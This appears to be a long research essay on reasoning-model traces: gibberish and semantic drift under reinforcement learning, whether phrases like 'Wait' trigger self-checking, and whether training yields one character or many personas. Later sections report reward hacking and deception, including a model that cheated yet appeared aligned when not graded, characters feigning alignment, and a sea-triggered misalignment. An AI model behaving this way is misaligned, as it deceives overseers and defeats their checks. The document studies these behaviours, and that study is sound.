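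Jose found the re-run convincing, and accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper doesn't properly support some of its claims. He also said that GPT-4o had marked some text as illegible when it was only hard to follow. He still thinks the tests on QwQ are interesting and suspects that QwQ's results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident of this. For R1, the re-run largely settles the earlier disagreement about hosting.

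Reinforcement learning can still produce real gibberish. Meta's report on CWM, an open model for writing code, says that gibberish usually lowers the reward and becomes rarer early in training. Later it can become more common again, especially in software engineering tasks, when some traces containing it succeed and training reinforces them. A commenter quotes this passage under 1a3orn's typology, and the pattern is what one would expect of an accidental habit.

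*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* deliberately produced strange wording in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by training it on school arithmetic with a sampling temperature of 1.5 and a small bonus for high entropy. In several runs, the model wrote more and more unrelated tokens, including fragments of code and words in Chinese, Thai and Korean, while its accuracy held steady or improved. The readable reasoning between these tokens still contained every step the model needed. With a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, the model wrote little or no gibberish.

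The high temperature evidently introduced the stray tokens. The model had to reach the answer despite them, and apparently learned to ignore them. When the researchers trained the model on about 64,000 problems from a broader set, gibberish appeared even without the entropy bonus, and some remained when they sampled at a temperature of 1. A few tokens, such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate", recurred in separate runs, so the gibberish wasn't entirely random.

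Another experiment reversed the KL penalty, so that the model was rewarded for moving away from the reference model. The model often solved the problem in ordinary English and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation, an easy way to diverge from the reference model without making the answer worse. When training sampled at temperature 0.3, the traces often stayed readable throughout.

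The researchers didn't test whether deleting the gibberish changed accuracy, but it probably had little effect because it appeared between complete steps. They also trained at unusually high temperatures and rewarded divergence, which developers don't normally do. The gibberish spread into the final answers as well as the traces.

### Is drift the default?

DeepSeek noticed that its models mixed languages under reinforcement learning, and for R1 it added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the trace that belong to the target language. DeepSeek reported that the reward slightly reduced performance.

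1a3orn argues from this drop in performance that aimless drift can't be the whole explanation. If the wording had drifted for no reason, correcting it shouldn't make the model perform worse. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the reward also penalises bilingual shorthand that the model learned from people and may be using well, and training on any second objective can make the model less accurate. The reward also measures only which language each word belongs to. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" are English, so a trace full of o3's private vocabulary could get a perfect score.

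Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to wording if developers take no countermeasures. Some, including people who have worked on o3's traces, expect semantic drift by default, because a reward for correct answers doesn't require words to keep their usual meanings and people's private notes drift similarly. They cite o3 and CWM, and note that DeepSeek found R1-Zero's traces hard to read and began R1's training with cleaned-up ones. They worry that a trace could look like English and still mislead someone who reads it to check on the model, though they don't claim that models will invent an alien language.

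Their critics think that whether the wording becomes strange depends mostly on the traces a model starts from and on how well the developer runs the training. A model that starts with readable reasoning can stay readable. They suspect o3's wording came from a flawed training process, and later OpenAI models could have picked up some of it by training on o3's traces. The critics also point out that o3 writes more strangely than several models that have probably had more reinforcement learning.

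Defenders of the drift theory reply that nobody outside these companies knows whether they trained the traces to be readable, so a readable trace from a closed training process is weak evidence of how traces turn out without such training. The critics ask what observation could count against the theory if odd traces are evidence of drift and normal ones are evidence of hidden countermeasures. They add that the only later intervention on o3's traces known to outsiders seems to have made them worse.

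Defenders of the drift explanation answer that fine-tuning on traces is different from letting a grader see them during reinforcement learning, so a surprising result from one is weak evidence about the other. That seems right, though it also makes it harder to predict what any unknown countermeasure would have done.

Both sides have used Jose's scores of 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1. The R1 score came from the faulty host, so without a similar re-run of R1-Zero, the two scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek's countermeasures achieved very little.

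Claude's traces don't settle the question either. According to the critics, Anthropic has said that it trained Claude's traces directly until the Claude 4.5 models. It has also reportedly acknowledged that in some training episodes, graders mistakenly saw the traces of several recent models. The plain style is unlikely to come mainly from summaries, since Anthropic reportedly summarised only about 5% of the Claude 4 models' traces before showing them to users.

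Claude stayed readable after the direct training ended, which fits the view that a good start is enough. The accidental exposure weakens this evidence, because the graders may have favoured readable traces. Even without it, the newer models would have inherited a style shaped by earlier training, because they began by fine-tuning on older models' traces. We therefore can't learn from them what happens to a model that never had such training.

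A proper test would start with an open base model whose training data is known, apply a long run of reinforcement learning with no reward for brevity or consistent language, and track how word meanings change between saved versions. Olmo 3's zero-RL run is probably the closest so far. The use of "wait" spread from questioning results to restating correct ones, which looks like a small shift in meaning in a model with a documented history. The text remained perfectly readable.

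## Do the self-checking phrases do any work?

Reasoning models catch some of their mistakes by checking, but they mostly don't need the phrases that introduce the checks. A model that can't write "Wait" usually re-examines its work in other words, and the checks that follow "Wait" often just confirm what the model already had.

Suppose a model works out 17 × 24, gets 398 instead of 408, and writes "Wait". The word may be a trigger, without which the model would have moved on and answered 398. It may be a companion, if the model was about to redo the multiplication anyway and could just as well have written "Checking the product". Or it may be an empty habit, if the model writes "Wait, 398" and carries on. A reader can often spot an empty habit from the next few lines. Telling a trigger from a companion takes an experiment, because a real check follows in both cases.

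| Test | Trigger | Companion | Empty habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the phrase while the model writes | The model checks less | The model checks as much, in other words | Only the length changes |
| Insert the phrase where the model didn't write it | The model checks more | Little changes | Little changes |
| Delete the phrase and the check after it, then ask for the answer | More wrong answers | More wrong answers | No change |
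| Read the model's internal state | Its preferred answer shifts after the phrase | Its preferred answer may shift before the phrase | No shift |

Deleting only the self-checking phrase from a finished trace is a weak test of whether the phrase triggers checking, because the check that followed it is still there. Measuring only accuracy can also mislead, because banning a phrase that does trigger checks won't lower accuracy if those checks never find a mistake.

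### Checks after a first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what models do after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 traces on mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, and had a language model find every point where a trace stated a candidate answer. They called the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one.

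A high share of confirmations doesn't by itself mean that the checking is poor. A model that gets 80 of 100 problems right at first, reflects three times on each, and never misses an error would correct 20 answers in 300 reflections. Its accuracy would rise by 20 percentage points, even though 93% of its reflections would be confirmations. In the models that Kang and colleagues studied, reflections used between 17% and 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. This small gain is better evidence that the checks seldom correct anything.

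Self-checking does fix some errors, though. Kang and colleagues trained a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B as soon as it stated a candidate answer, which removed all the later checks. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and traces became 30% shorter. The largest drop was on AIME 2025, from 70.8% to 65.0%. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the detector stopping the model at the wrong place.

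These results cover only checks that come after a first answer. If a model writes "Wait" halfway through a calculation and fixes a slip, that counts as part of the first attempt. Kang and colleagues also identified reflections by the answers around them, whatever words the model used, so the results are about these later checks in general rather than particular phrases.

Reflections may help more in training than when the model is answering a question. Kang and colleagues cut traces off after one to six candidate answers and fine-tuned models on sets of equal total length. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored about 4 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same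 problem. Training on more examples of successful correction didn't help. Whatever the share of such examples, the models followed a wrong candidate with a right one only about 4–6% of the time.

### Banning and inserting the words

Researchers ban a word by setting its probability to zero whenever the model is about to write it. A milder version only makes the word less likely. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) did this to eight expressions, including "wait", "hmm" and "but", in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. Accuracy barely fell at any level of difficulty, and responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) chose its banned words by running QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and taking the 15 most frequent reflective keywords.

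*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) banned a longer list of words, including "I" and "we". This is a different team from the Yu teams that studied entropy and outcome rewards. They also banned random words, such as "near" and "large", to see whether any ban would have the same effect. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the larger of their two models, a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had also fine-tuned on R1's output.

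| Test | No ban | Ban on markers | Ban on random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 |

Banning the markers did less harm than banning random words, and on three of the four tests it helped. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was less robust, and its accuracy on AIME fell from 15.1% to 10.1%. The improvements may partly reflect a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. If a ban shortens traces, the model can solve some problems on which it would otherwise have run out of tokens.

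When markers such as "Wait" were banned, the larger model still checked its work. On GSM8K, almost all the responses that had contained reflection still did, according to a language model acting as judge. In one response, the model wrote, "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer. This is what one would expect if "Wait" accompanies checking rather than triggering it. But checking might still need some phrase to trigger it, because "There must be a mistake" could be a trigger too.

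Yu and colleagues saw a different effect when they instructed the model in the prompt to use formal, objective language and avoid the markers. Many of its GSM8K responses then contained no reflection, and accuracy fell to 87.7%. On MMLU-Pro, the instruction sometimes made "wait" more common. Asking for a different tone can evidently change how a model works as well as how it writes, so it is a poor way to test the effect of a single word.

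The strongest evidence that the markers matter comes from larger models. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) identified the words that were more likely to open a paragraph in wrong traces than in correct ones. For R1-Distill-32B, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output, these were "wait", "alternatively", "but", "in" and "if". Suppressing them lowered the model's average accuracy on three tests from 81.0% to 77.3%. Suppressing words typical of correct traces, such as "therefore", lowered it by only 0.8 points.

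QwQ-32B's accuracy also fell, from 74.7% to 70.1%, but its list of banned words included "the", "this" and "in" and didn't include "wait". Hwang and colleagues didn't ban random words as a comparison, so we can't tell how much of either drop comes from losing the self-checking phrases and how much from losing ordinary words.

There is less evidence from inserting words. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, adding a single "wait" to a trace made the word about 100 times as likely at later positions. It is unclear whether adding it also triggers useful checks, and the insertion test on Olmo 3 was inconclusive.

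Some developers insert "wait" deliberately to make a model reason for longer, a technique called budget forcing. Hwang and colleagues propose that it works because a model finds the answer once "wait" has appeared more than some threshold number of times, but they didn't test this. The extra text also gives the model more room to calculate. To separate the effect of the word from the effect of the extra length, researchers would have to insert a neutral phrase that extends the trace by the same amount.

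### Reading the model's internal state

A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to predict which of four options each model would eventually choose, using only its activations up to a given point in the trace.

On a history question about the term "New World Order", the probe predicted R1's final answer with more than 90% confidence before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but this apparent deliberation probably settled nothing. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that is correct in Python 2. At step 38, R1 turned to how Python 3 differs, and then both the text and the probe's prediction changed.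 This trace seems to record a real change of mind.

To see how common each pattern is, Boppana and colleagues had another model mark every step in R1's traces that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish in 215 of 522 traces. Those traces had 2 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the rest.

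The abstract describes the turns as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts of belief, but a ratio of about two to one is too small to support that. A simpler explanation for the result is that hard questions probably make a model both less confident and more likely to write "Wait", even if the word does nothing. The same objection applies to Hwang and colleagues' counts. In R1-Distill-32B, "Wait" had an average probability of 25.8% at the start of a paragraph in wrong traces and 15.4% in correct ones, but wrong traces tend to come from harder problems.

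Timing would be better evidence, because a phrase that triggers a change has to come before it. For R1 on the multiple-choice questions, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as in stretches without one. This suggests that the model's answer changed before it wrote about reconsidering. The pattern disappeared on harder science questions. In gpt-oss, turns in the text tended to come before the shift instead, and the results changed substantially with the length of the window. Boppana and colleagues conclude that no simple pattern holds. The probes can show that some deliberation is performative, but they can't yet show whether the phrases trigger changes or only accompany them.

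### Training on the manner of reasoning

Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, asked whether a model can learn to reason from imitations of a reasoning model's traces. Using a template based on their analysis of 17,000 successful traces, they instructed GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, to frame the problem, explore, verify and combine its findings, and to start each shift with a phrase such as "Wait", "What if" or "Let me double-check".

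They then fine-tuned three models on about 18,000 of the resulting traces, all with correct answers, and fine-tuned copies of the same models on an equal number of traces from R1. In another version, they altered GPT-4o's traces to end in a wrong answer. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

| Training data | Llama 3.2, 3B | Ministral, 8B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
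| Questions and answers without traces | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o's traces with wrong answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4o's traces with correct answers | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |

The imitations produced about nine-tenths of the gain from R1's own traces in the two smaller models, but only about half in the largest. Even traces with wrong answers helped more than no traces.

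The experiment can't fully support the paper's title. Lippmann and Yang acknowledge that the imitations contain correct reasoning up to the final answer, so they contain more than style. The template also told GPT-4o to test its results and consider alternatives, so it prescribed reasoning steps as well as wording. To find out what the phrases contribute, researchers would need traces with the same reasoning but without "Wait" or "Let me double-check". The experiment does show that a model can learn R1's style, and much of its accuracy on these problems, from text that no reasoning model wrote.

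### When repetition fails

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (ICML 2026) finds that open reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same text at low sampling temperatures. Harder problems cause more looping, and larger models loop less. Small models fine-tuned on a larger model's traces can loop a lot even when the larger model rarely does, so they can pick up its way of reasoning without the ability to get to the next step.

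The study demonstrates two causes in an artificial task where a model has to find a path through a network. One is a kind of risk aversion. When the right next step is hard to learn but returning to points already visited is easy, the model gives returning relatively more probability.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.3 to restating its last line and divides the other 0.7 equally among ten possible next steps. At temperature 1, it restates the line 30% of the time and does so five times in a row in about 1 case in 400. At temperature 0.5, restating rises to 65%, and five in a row to about 11%. A model that always picks the most likely option would restate the line forever. In practice, looping may start sooner, since one "wait" makes the next more likely.

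The other cause doesn't depend on difficulty. Even when several moves are equally good, the model tends to repeat the same error, and so keeps choosing the same few moves.

A higher temperature breaks many of the loops, but the traces remain much longer than necessary. The study therefore treats temperature as a stopgap and recommends changes to training. In a loop, the model repeats a phrase like "let me check again" without checking anything, which may also delay the step that would solve the problem.

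### Does the same phrase mean the same procedure?

The best direct comparison is between R1-Distill-32B and s1.1-32B, which both learned "wait" from R1's traces. Both are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, but DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-32B on about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B learned from only about 1,000.

Hwang and colleagues cut off reasoning traces from s1.1 and R1-Distill at successive points, forced an answer each time, and tracked the probability of the correct answer, which usually jumped at some point instead of rising steadily. Before the jump, s1.1 wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often as R1-Distill. But a "wait" from R1-Distill was about four times as likely to be followed, within 384 tokens, by a rise of more than 80 percentage points in that probability. After the jump, when "wait" mostly introduces a recheck, the two models used it about equally often.

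Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that "wait" caused the rises. Every trace has a point where the probability rises most, and any "wait" shortly before it will look productive. That problem affects both models, so the difference between them still suggests that s1.1 learned to write "wait" but was worse than the other model at learning when to stop and rethink.

A shared phrase is therefore decent evidence that two models share training data, but weak evidence that they follow the same procedure. To show that they do, researchers would have to compare whether each model recalculates or only restates after the phrase, and how often it revises a step that is wrong. The planted-error test on Olmo 3 measured part of this, and the link between "wait" and real errors changed during the training of that single model.

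## What would tell one policy from a shared register?

Both accounts predict a uniform voice, so finding one doesn't favor either. To tell them apart, researchers have to give a model different personas and compare its choices as well as its writing. If the traces sound alike across personas, similar choices would fit the single-policy account, while different choices would fit the shared-register account.

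### The two accounts, stated exactly

Since any model has exactly one policy in the technical sense, the single-policy account has to mean that the model's aims, traits and choices no longer vary with the persona it is playing. Write p for the persona that the preceding text sets up, s for the situation and c for what the model does. Conduct is consolidated if

π(c | p, s) ≈ π(c | s),

which means that knowing the persona no longer helps anyone predict what the model will do.

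The test has to use situations where the personas ought to differ. A pirate and a judge should both say that 17 × 24 is 408, so their agreement doesn't help distinguish one policy from a shared register. An earlier version of the model must also have varied more across personas, since otherwise training didn't consolidate anything.

- **Single-policy account:** before reinforcement learning, the model's conduct varied with its persona. Now it hardly does, and the uniform voice belongs to the one set of dispositions that remains.
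- **Shared-register account:** every persona now writes its trace in nearly the same way, but the personas' aims, traits and choices differ about as much as they did before.

Another possibility is that the model **inherited** the voice from traces in its training data, in which case the voice is no evidence about character. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours* suggest that this may be partly true of OpenAI's models after o3. Or style and character may be **partly coupled**, so that a change in one brings a smaller change in the other.

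| | Conduct varies with the persona | Conduct stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace style varies with the persona** | Separate characters with separate voices | One character that does impressions |
| **Trace style stays the same** | Shared-register account | Single-policy account |

An inherited voice puts a model in the bottom row but does not determine its column. Partial coupling has no cell of its own because it is a claim about how models move between cells. If training makes the style more uniform, a coupled model should move from the top left towards the bottom right. Testing this requires changing the style and checking whether the conduct changes too.

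*What would it mean if assistants are privileged* describes a model that seems to belong in the bottom left. In its trials, two open models continued the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. Qwen 3 32B slipped into its thinking style, with "Okay" and "Hmm", even outside the thinking tags. But it continued dangerous instructions much more readily as the user than as the assistant. Gemma 4 31B could barely play the user, and either repeated one word endlessly or turned back into the assistant. The post uses the term "dominance" for one persona spreading through the whole model like this. The trials were informal and had no counts, so they are useful as illustrations of the cells but only weak evidence of where either model belongs.

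### A worked example

Suppose a model plays two personas equally often and faces the same decision each time. The figures are invented.

| | Persona A | Persona B | Information shared with the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace is clipped | 95% | 93% | 0.001 bits |
| Model takes the risky option | 80% | 20% | 0.28 bits |

The last column gives the mutual information, which is how much learning the persona reduces uncertainty about the style or the choice:

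I(P; X) = H(X) − H(X | P).

Overall, 94% of the traces are clipped, so the entropy of the style is 0.3274 bits. Within the two personas it is 0.2864 and 0.3659 bits, averaging 0.3262, so persona and style share only about 0.0013 bits. The choice splits evenly overall, which is 1 bit of entropy. Within each persona its entropy is 0.722 bits, so persona and choice share 0.278 bits.

With two equally likely personas, the persona can share at most 1 bit of information with the style or the choice. Someone guessing the persona from the style alone would be right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, but from the choice alone they would be right 80% of the time, which is the shared-register pattern. If the two personas had instead chosen the risky option 80% and 20% of the time before reinforcement learning, and 52% and 48% after it, the persona and the choice would also share only about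 0.001 bits, and the model would fit the single-policy account.

In real measurements, small samples make mutual information look larger than it is. With two personas and a yes-or-no measure, chance alone produces about 0.72/N bits on average, where N is the number of traces. For 200 traces, that is 0.0036 bits, almost three times the true value for style here. Researchers can correct for this by shuffling the persona labels and measuring how much information seems to remain.

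A crude measure of style can also miss a difference between personas. Two personas might both write clipped traces, but if persona A writes "perhaps" in 70% of its traces and persona B in 30%, that word alone gives 0.12 bits of information about which persona wrote a trace. A classifier trained to guess the persona from the whole trace would be safer.

Pooling different situations can also hide differences in conduct. Suppose persona A takes the risky option 80% of the time when money is at stake and 20% of the time when health is, while persona B does the reverse. Averaged over both situations, each persona takes the risk half the time, so the shared information between persona and choice is zero, even though it is 0.28 bits within each situation.

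Choosing which situations to test may be the hardest part. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model usually behaved normally but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in unrelated contexts. Tests that never mentioned the sea would have suggested that the model had a single, well-behaved character.

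### Who has defended these accounts?

Most people who have written about this argue over whether a model still works by playing characters after heavy reinforcement learning. Few discuss the uniform voice, so their positions only partly match the two accounts.

The scenario *AI 2027* comes close to the single-policy account. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' essay on persona selection posted a passage from it, in which a model begins with circuitry for simulating any author. Alignment training then fixes some of the inputs to that circuitry, so that the model always simulates a helpful, harmless and honest chatbot. Further training to complete tasks gradually distorts this identity, for example by changing what counts as "honest". When another participant asked whether some alien agency was supposed to form behind the Assistant, the commenter replied that it was "the same Assistant stuff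 the whole way through". On this view, training changes a single character until it resembles nobody in the pretraining data.

*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post by a user called humanityfirst, uses reasoning traces to argue that under strong reinforcement learning "the persona frame completely breaks". It imagines a model trained on text by rude Larry, polite Bob and clever, honest Alice. Fine-tuning makes the model write less like Larry without erasing him. The post argues that if reinforcement learning only chose among such characters, the reasoning should stay broadly human-like, whereas under enough pressure it becomes harder to read.

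Strange wording doesn't establish the single-policy account. It can be an accidental habit, which training would reinforce no matter which character the model was playing. And even if the model no longer resembled any human character, it could still pursue different aims in different situations.

On the other side, Marks and colleagues treat the Assistant as one of many characters, but are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view (named after a fictional monster), in which the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other is the "operating system" view, in which the model is a neutral simulator and only the characters have aims. An intermediate view adds a simple "router" that picks whichever character suits the occasion. In the discussion under the essay, one defender of the operating-system view attributed nearly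 all the agency to the Assistant. That would put the Assistant in charge, but the other characters could still exist.

The most direct argument against a single consolidated character comes from Jan Betley (2026), who proposes in *RL creates split personas* that a heavily trained model learns to adopt whichever persona is most likely to earn the reward in each context. Suppose a coding task rewards cheating. Training on it teaches the model that cheating is fine both in general and in tasks like this one. Training on other tasks cancels much of the general lesson, but part of the narrower one survives. The model may then cheat in complicated coding tasks but behave ethically in conversation.

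Betley contrasts this with the idea of one persona that always works out what the grader wants and does it. He says he doesn't know which idea is better and that his own is "far from being proven". He reports no new experiments, but a comment under his post quotes a risk report on a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained on a wide range of cheating. That model sought reward, even by harmful or deceptive means, but appeared aligned when nothing suggested reward or grading.

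If Betley is right, conduct varies more than the single-policy account allows. But his personas depend on the type of task, whereas the shared-register account applies to any persona the preceding text sets up. A model could be ruthless in every coding task and kind in every conversation, whether a user had asked it to be a pirate or a judge.

### From one voice to one character

The argument for a single character needs four premises.

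1. The traces sound the same whichever persona the model is playing.
2. The voice in a trace belongs to the character that decides what to do.
3. Characters that sound the same have the same dispositions.
4. The dispositions that show in the traces also hold outside the tasks used in training.

**The same voice under every persona.** Most of the evidence for a uniform voice comes from models working on mathematics, science and code as their default selves, so it shows that the voice is steady across tasks but not whether it is steady across personas. *Thinking in Character* (2025) reports that reasoning models' traces tend to stay structured and formal during role-play. But the earlier comparisons between models showed that software can distinguish traces that a reader might attribute to one writer, and it could also distinguish two personas whose traces read alike.

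Marks and colleagues say it is unclear whether models treat a trace as the Assistant's thoughts or as a calculation that helps simulate the Assistant. Some readers think this differs between developers, with Claude's traces reading like the Assistant thinking and OpenAI's like a detached planner working out what the Assistant should say.

In her working notes, a novelist may write "Anna lies here, she's scared of him" about one character and "Tom pays the bill, too proud not to" about another. Both notes are in her own clipped style, though Anna and Tom have little in common. If a trace is more like these notes than like a character's diary, we should expect one voice even from a model with many characters.

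A defender of the single-policy account could answer that the planner is then the single character, but the planner's own aims would matter only if they affected what the characters do. Marks and colleagues similarly distinguish a faithful actor, who sets aside his own goals while in character, from an unfaithful one, who might have Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. The planner would make the characters act alike only if it were like the unfaithful actor.

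A single trace may reflect more than one persona. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) investigates reasoning through the personas in it, and *A closer look at the societies of thought paper* quotes a claim that reasoning models simulate debates among agents with distinct personalities.

**Does a similar voice mean a similar character?** Wording is often a good clue to character. *LLMs roleplay characters* gives the example of two unfinished texts, a slangy comparison of the *Lord of the Rings* films and a notice that a board meeting has moved to Thursday. A reader quickly forms a picture of each author, and a language model has to do something similar to continue each text well.

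Through this link, training can change a model's character. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and said the United States had 38 states. This is good evidence for partial coupling, since changing the model's vocabulary also changed what it claimed about the world.

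But the same words can imply different things depending on why they are there. Training a model to slip insecure code into its answers can make it express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues report that training on the same code does not make the model broadly misaligned if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. By analogy, a clipped style may have little effect on character if the model has learned that everyone writes that way when working something out.

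The two doctors whose ward notes look alike show that a shared register doesn't imply a shared policy, since one orders every test and the other waits. But the way notes are written can also make their writers act more alike. If the hospital adds a box labelled "What else could this be?" to its form, both doctors will fill it in, and the one who tends to wait may start ordering more tests, though his bedside manner will stay the same. Similarly, a reasoning model's habit of writing "Let me check" could make all its personas more careful with sums without changing their values.

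Dispositions learned in one domain can carry over to others. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved conduct beyond the training domains, and that the improvements persisted under adversarial pressure. So reinforcement learning can make conduct more uniform, at least when the reward targets conduct.

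A reward for correct answers isn't aimed at conduct in this way. Betley argues that such training pushes a model toward a consistent persona only where consistency helps earn the reward. A commenter on nostalgebraist's *the void* adds that many different characters would avoid misaligned outputs during training, including some that are only pretending to be aligned. These characters would behave differently from one another only in situations that training never covered, so we can't tell from uniform training answers which of them the model has learned.

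### From many voices to many characters

The opposite argument starts from the fact that a model may still be able to reason in other voices. It needs three premises.

1. With the right prompt or a little training, the model's traces can take on other voices.
2. A different voice brings different dispositions.
3. Those dispositions survived reinforcement learning, and the model isn't making them up to suit the request.

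If a prompt is enough to change the voice, the model already had the new one. A change produced by training is harder to interpret. *Thinking in Character* trained models to prefer reasoning that suited the character and the scene, and a model that can reason vividly in character afterward may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one.

**A model could change its voice and still make the same choices.** A novelist can write a convincing miser and a convincing saint without being either. If she had to decide each character's charitable donations with her own money, the amounts might well be the same. A model like this belongs in the top right of the table.

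*Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) found that giving models different persona descriptions did not make their probability judgements vary as much as people's do. This is only weak evidence of a single character, because people with very different characters can agree on how likely something is.

In a more relevant test, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. In one example, the model made the coin land on the preferred side 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. The pretrained version gave both sides about equal odds. So the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes in the user's voice.

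The comparison with a novelist fails in one respect, though. We can learn what she is really like from her life outside her books, but a model acts only through its output. If a model playing a reckless trader places reckless orders through a real account, its client loses the money whether or not the recklessness was a performance. So if a model's choices differ consistently where they have real effects, its conduct isn't uniform, even if we call those choices an act.

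Different conduct also doesn't show how many characters produce it. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies or switch to Bob, who honestly doesn't know, and its answer would be the same either way.

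A follow-up question about events in 2022 could help to show whether the model has switched to Bob or is still Alice and lying. If it has switched and stays with Bob, it should also be ignorant of those events, whereas a lying Alice would remember them. A participant in the discussion of Marks and colleagues' essay suggested instead training a probe on the model's internal state when its persona lies, and checking whether the probe also detects the switch.

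Evidence from inside models suggests that the characters are still there in some form. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes activation patterns for 275 character archetypes, from editor to ghost, in three open-weight models, including Qwen 3 32B. According to Marks and colleagues, the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in the pretrained versions of such models. But a model needs some representation of a ghost just to understand a ghost story, so having one doesn't mean that it guides the model's reasoning when the model plays a ghost.

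Researchers could also mistake obedience for character. A model that takes more risks when told "You are a reckless trader" may just be following an instruction. Measuring traits that the prompt doesn't mention would be more informative. For example, researchers could ask the model to play an 18th-century sea captain and see whether it admits a mistake or how it treats a subordinate. If those traits change as they did before reinforcement learning, the persona has probably survived. If only the traits in the prompt change, the model is more likely to be improvising.

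Researchers would also have to commit to their predictions before running these tests. One critic of Marks and colleagues argued that they could have explained the opposite of most of their results just as plausibly. He pointed out that most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the persona model could just as easily have "predicted" that training on such code would leave a model's character unchanged. The reply was that the code in the experiment was egregiously unsafe, and that what counts is the rise in malicious behaviour compared with the original model. The critic wasn't persuaded about the code, but he admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away.

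## Can a model reason in another voice?

Reasoning models usually keep the same style in their traces even when a user tells them to change it. In some open models, much of this comes from a fixed opening. If they can't begin with "Okay", or if someone else supplies the first word, they can often write the trace in Spanish or in capitals. These models can therefore still write in other styles after training, but this doesn't show that they can take on other characters.

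### How often models comply

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports a 2026 study of 13 models. OpenAI took problems from five existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the trace to each, such as to use only lower-case letters, avoid a keyword or add a given word to every sentence. The best model followed the instruction in 15.4% of its traces and the worst in 0.1%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction and then kept doing so, so misunderstanding isn't the main cause of the failures.

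Compliance fell more than tenfold while Olmo 3's zero-RL mathematics version was trained with reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning may explain part of this drop, since OpenAI also found that models complied less when they reasoned for longer. For example, if a trace passes only when every sentence complies, and the model gets each sentence right 98% of the time, about 13% of 100-sentence traces will pass but fewer than 2% of 200-sentence traces.

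Models follow the same kind of instruction much better in their answers than in their traces. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave six open models 300 questions, each with one of six instructions. The instruction applied to the trace in one version and to the answer in the other. The answer version also asked the model to write out its working in the answer, so that the two texts would be similar. On average, the models complied in 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of answers. When told to write in capitals or in JSON (a structured data format), no model ever did so in its trace, although gpt-oss-120b used JSON in 75% of its answers.

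The models can evidently write solutions in these formats. But a model has usually solved the problem by the time it writes its answer, whereas in the trace it has to solve the problem and follow the format at the same time. Kwon and colleagues found that compliance in traces was lower on harder sets of questions, even after allowing for length. The gap in compliance between answers and traces could therefore come from the difficulty of doing both tasks at once, from a fixed habit, or from a combination of the two.

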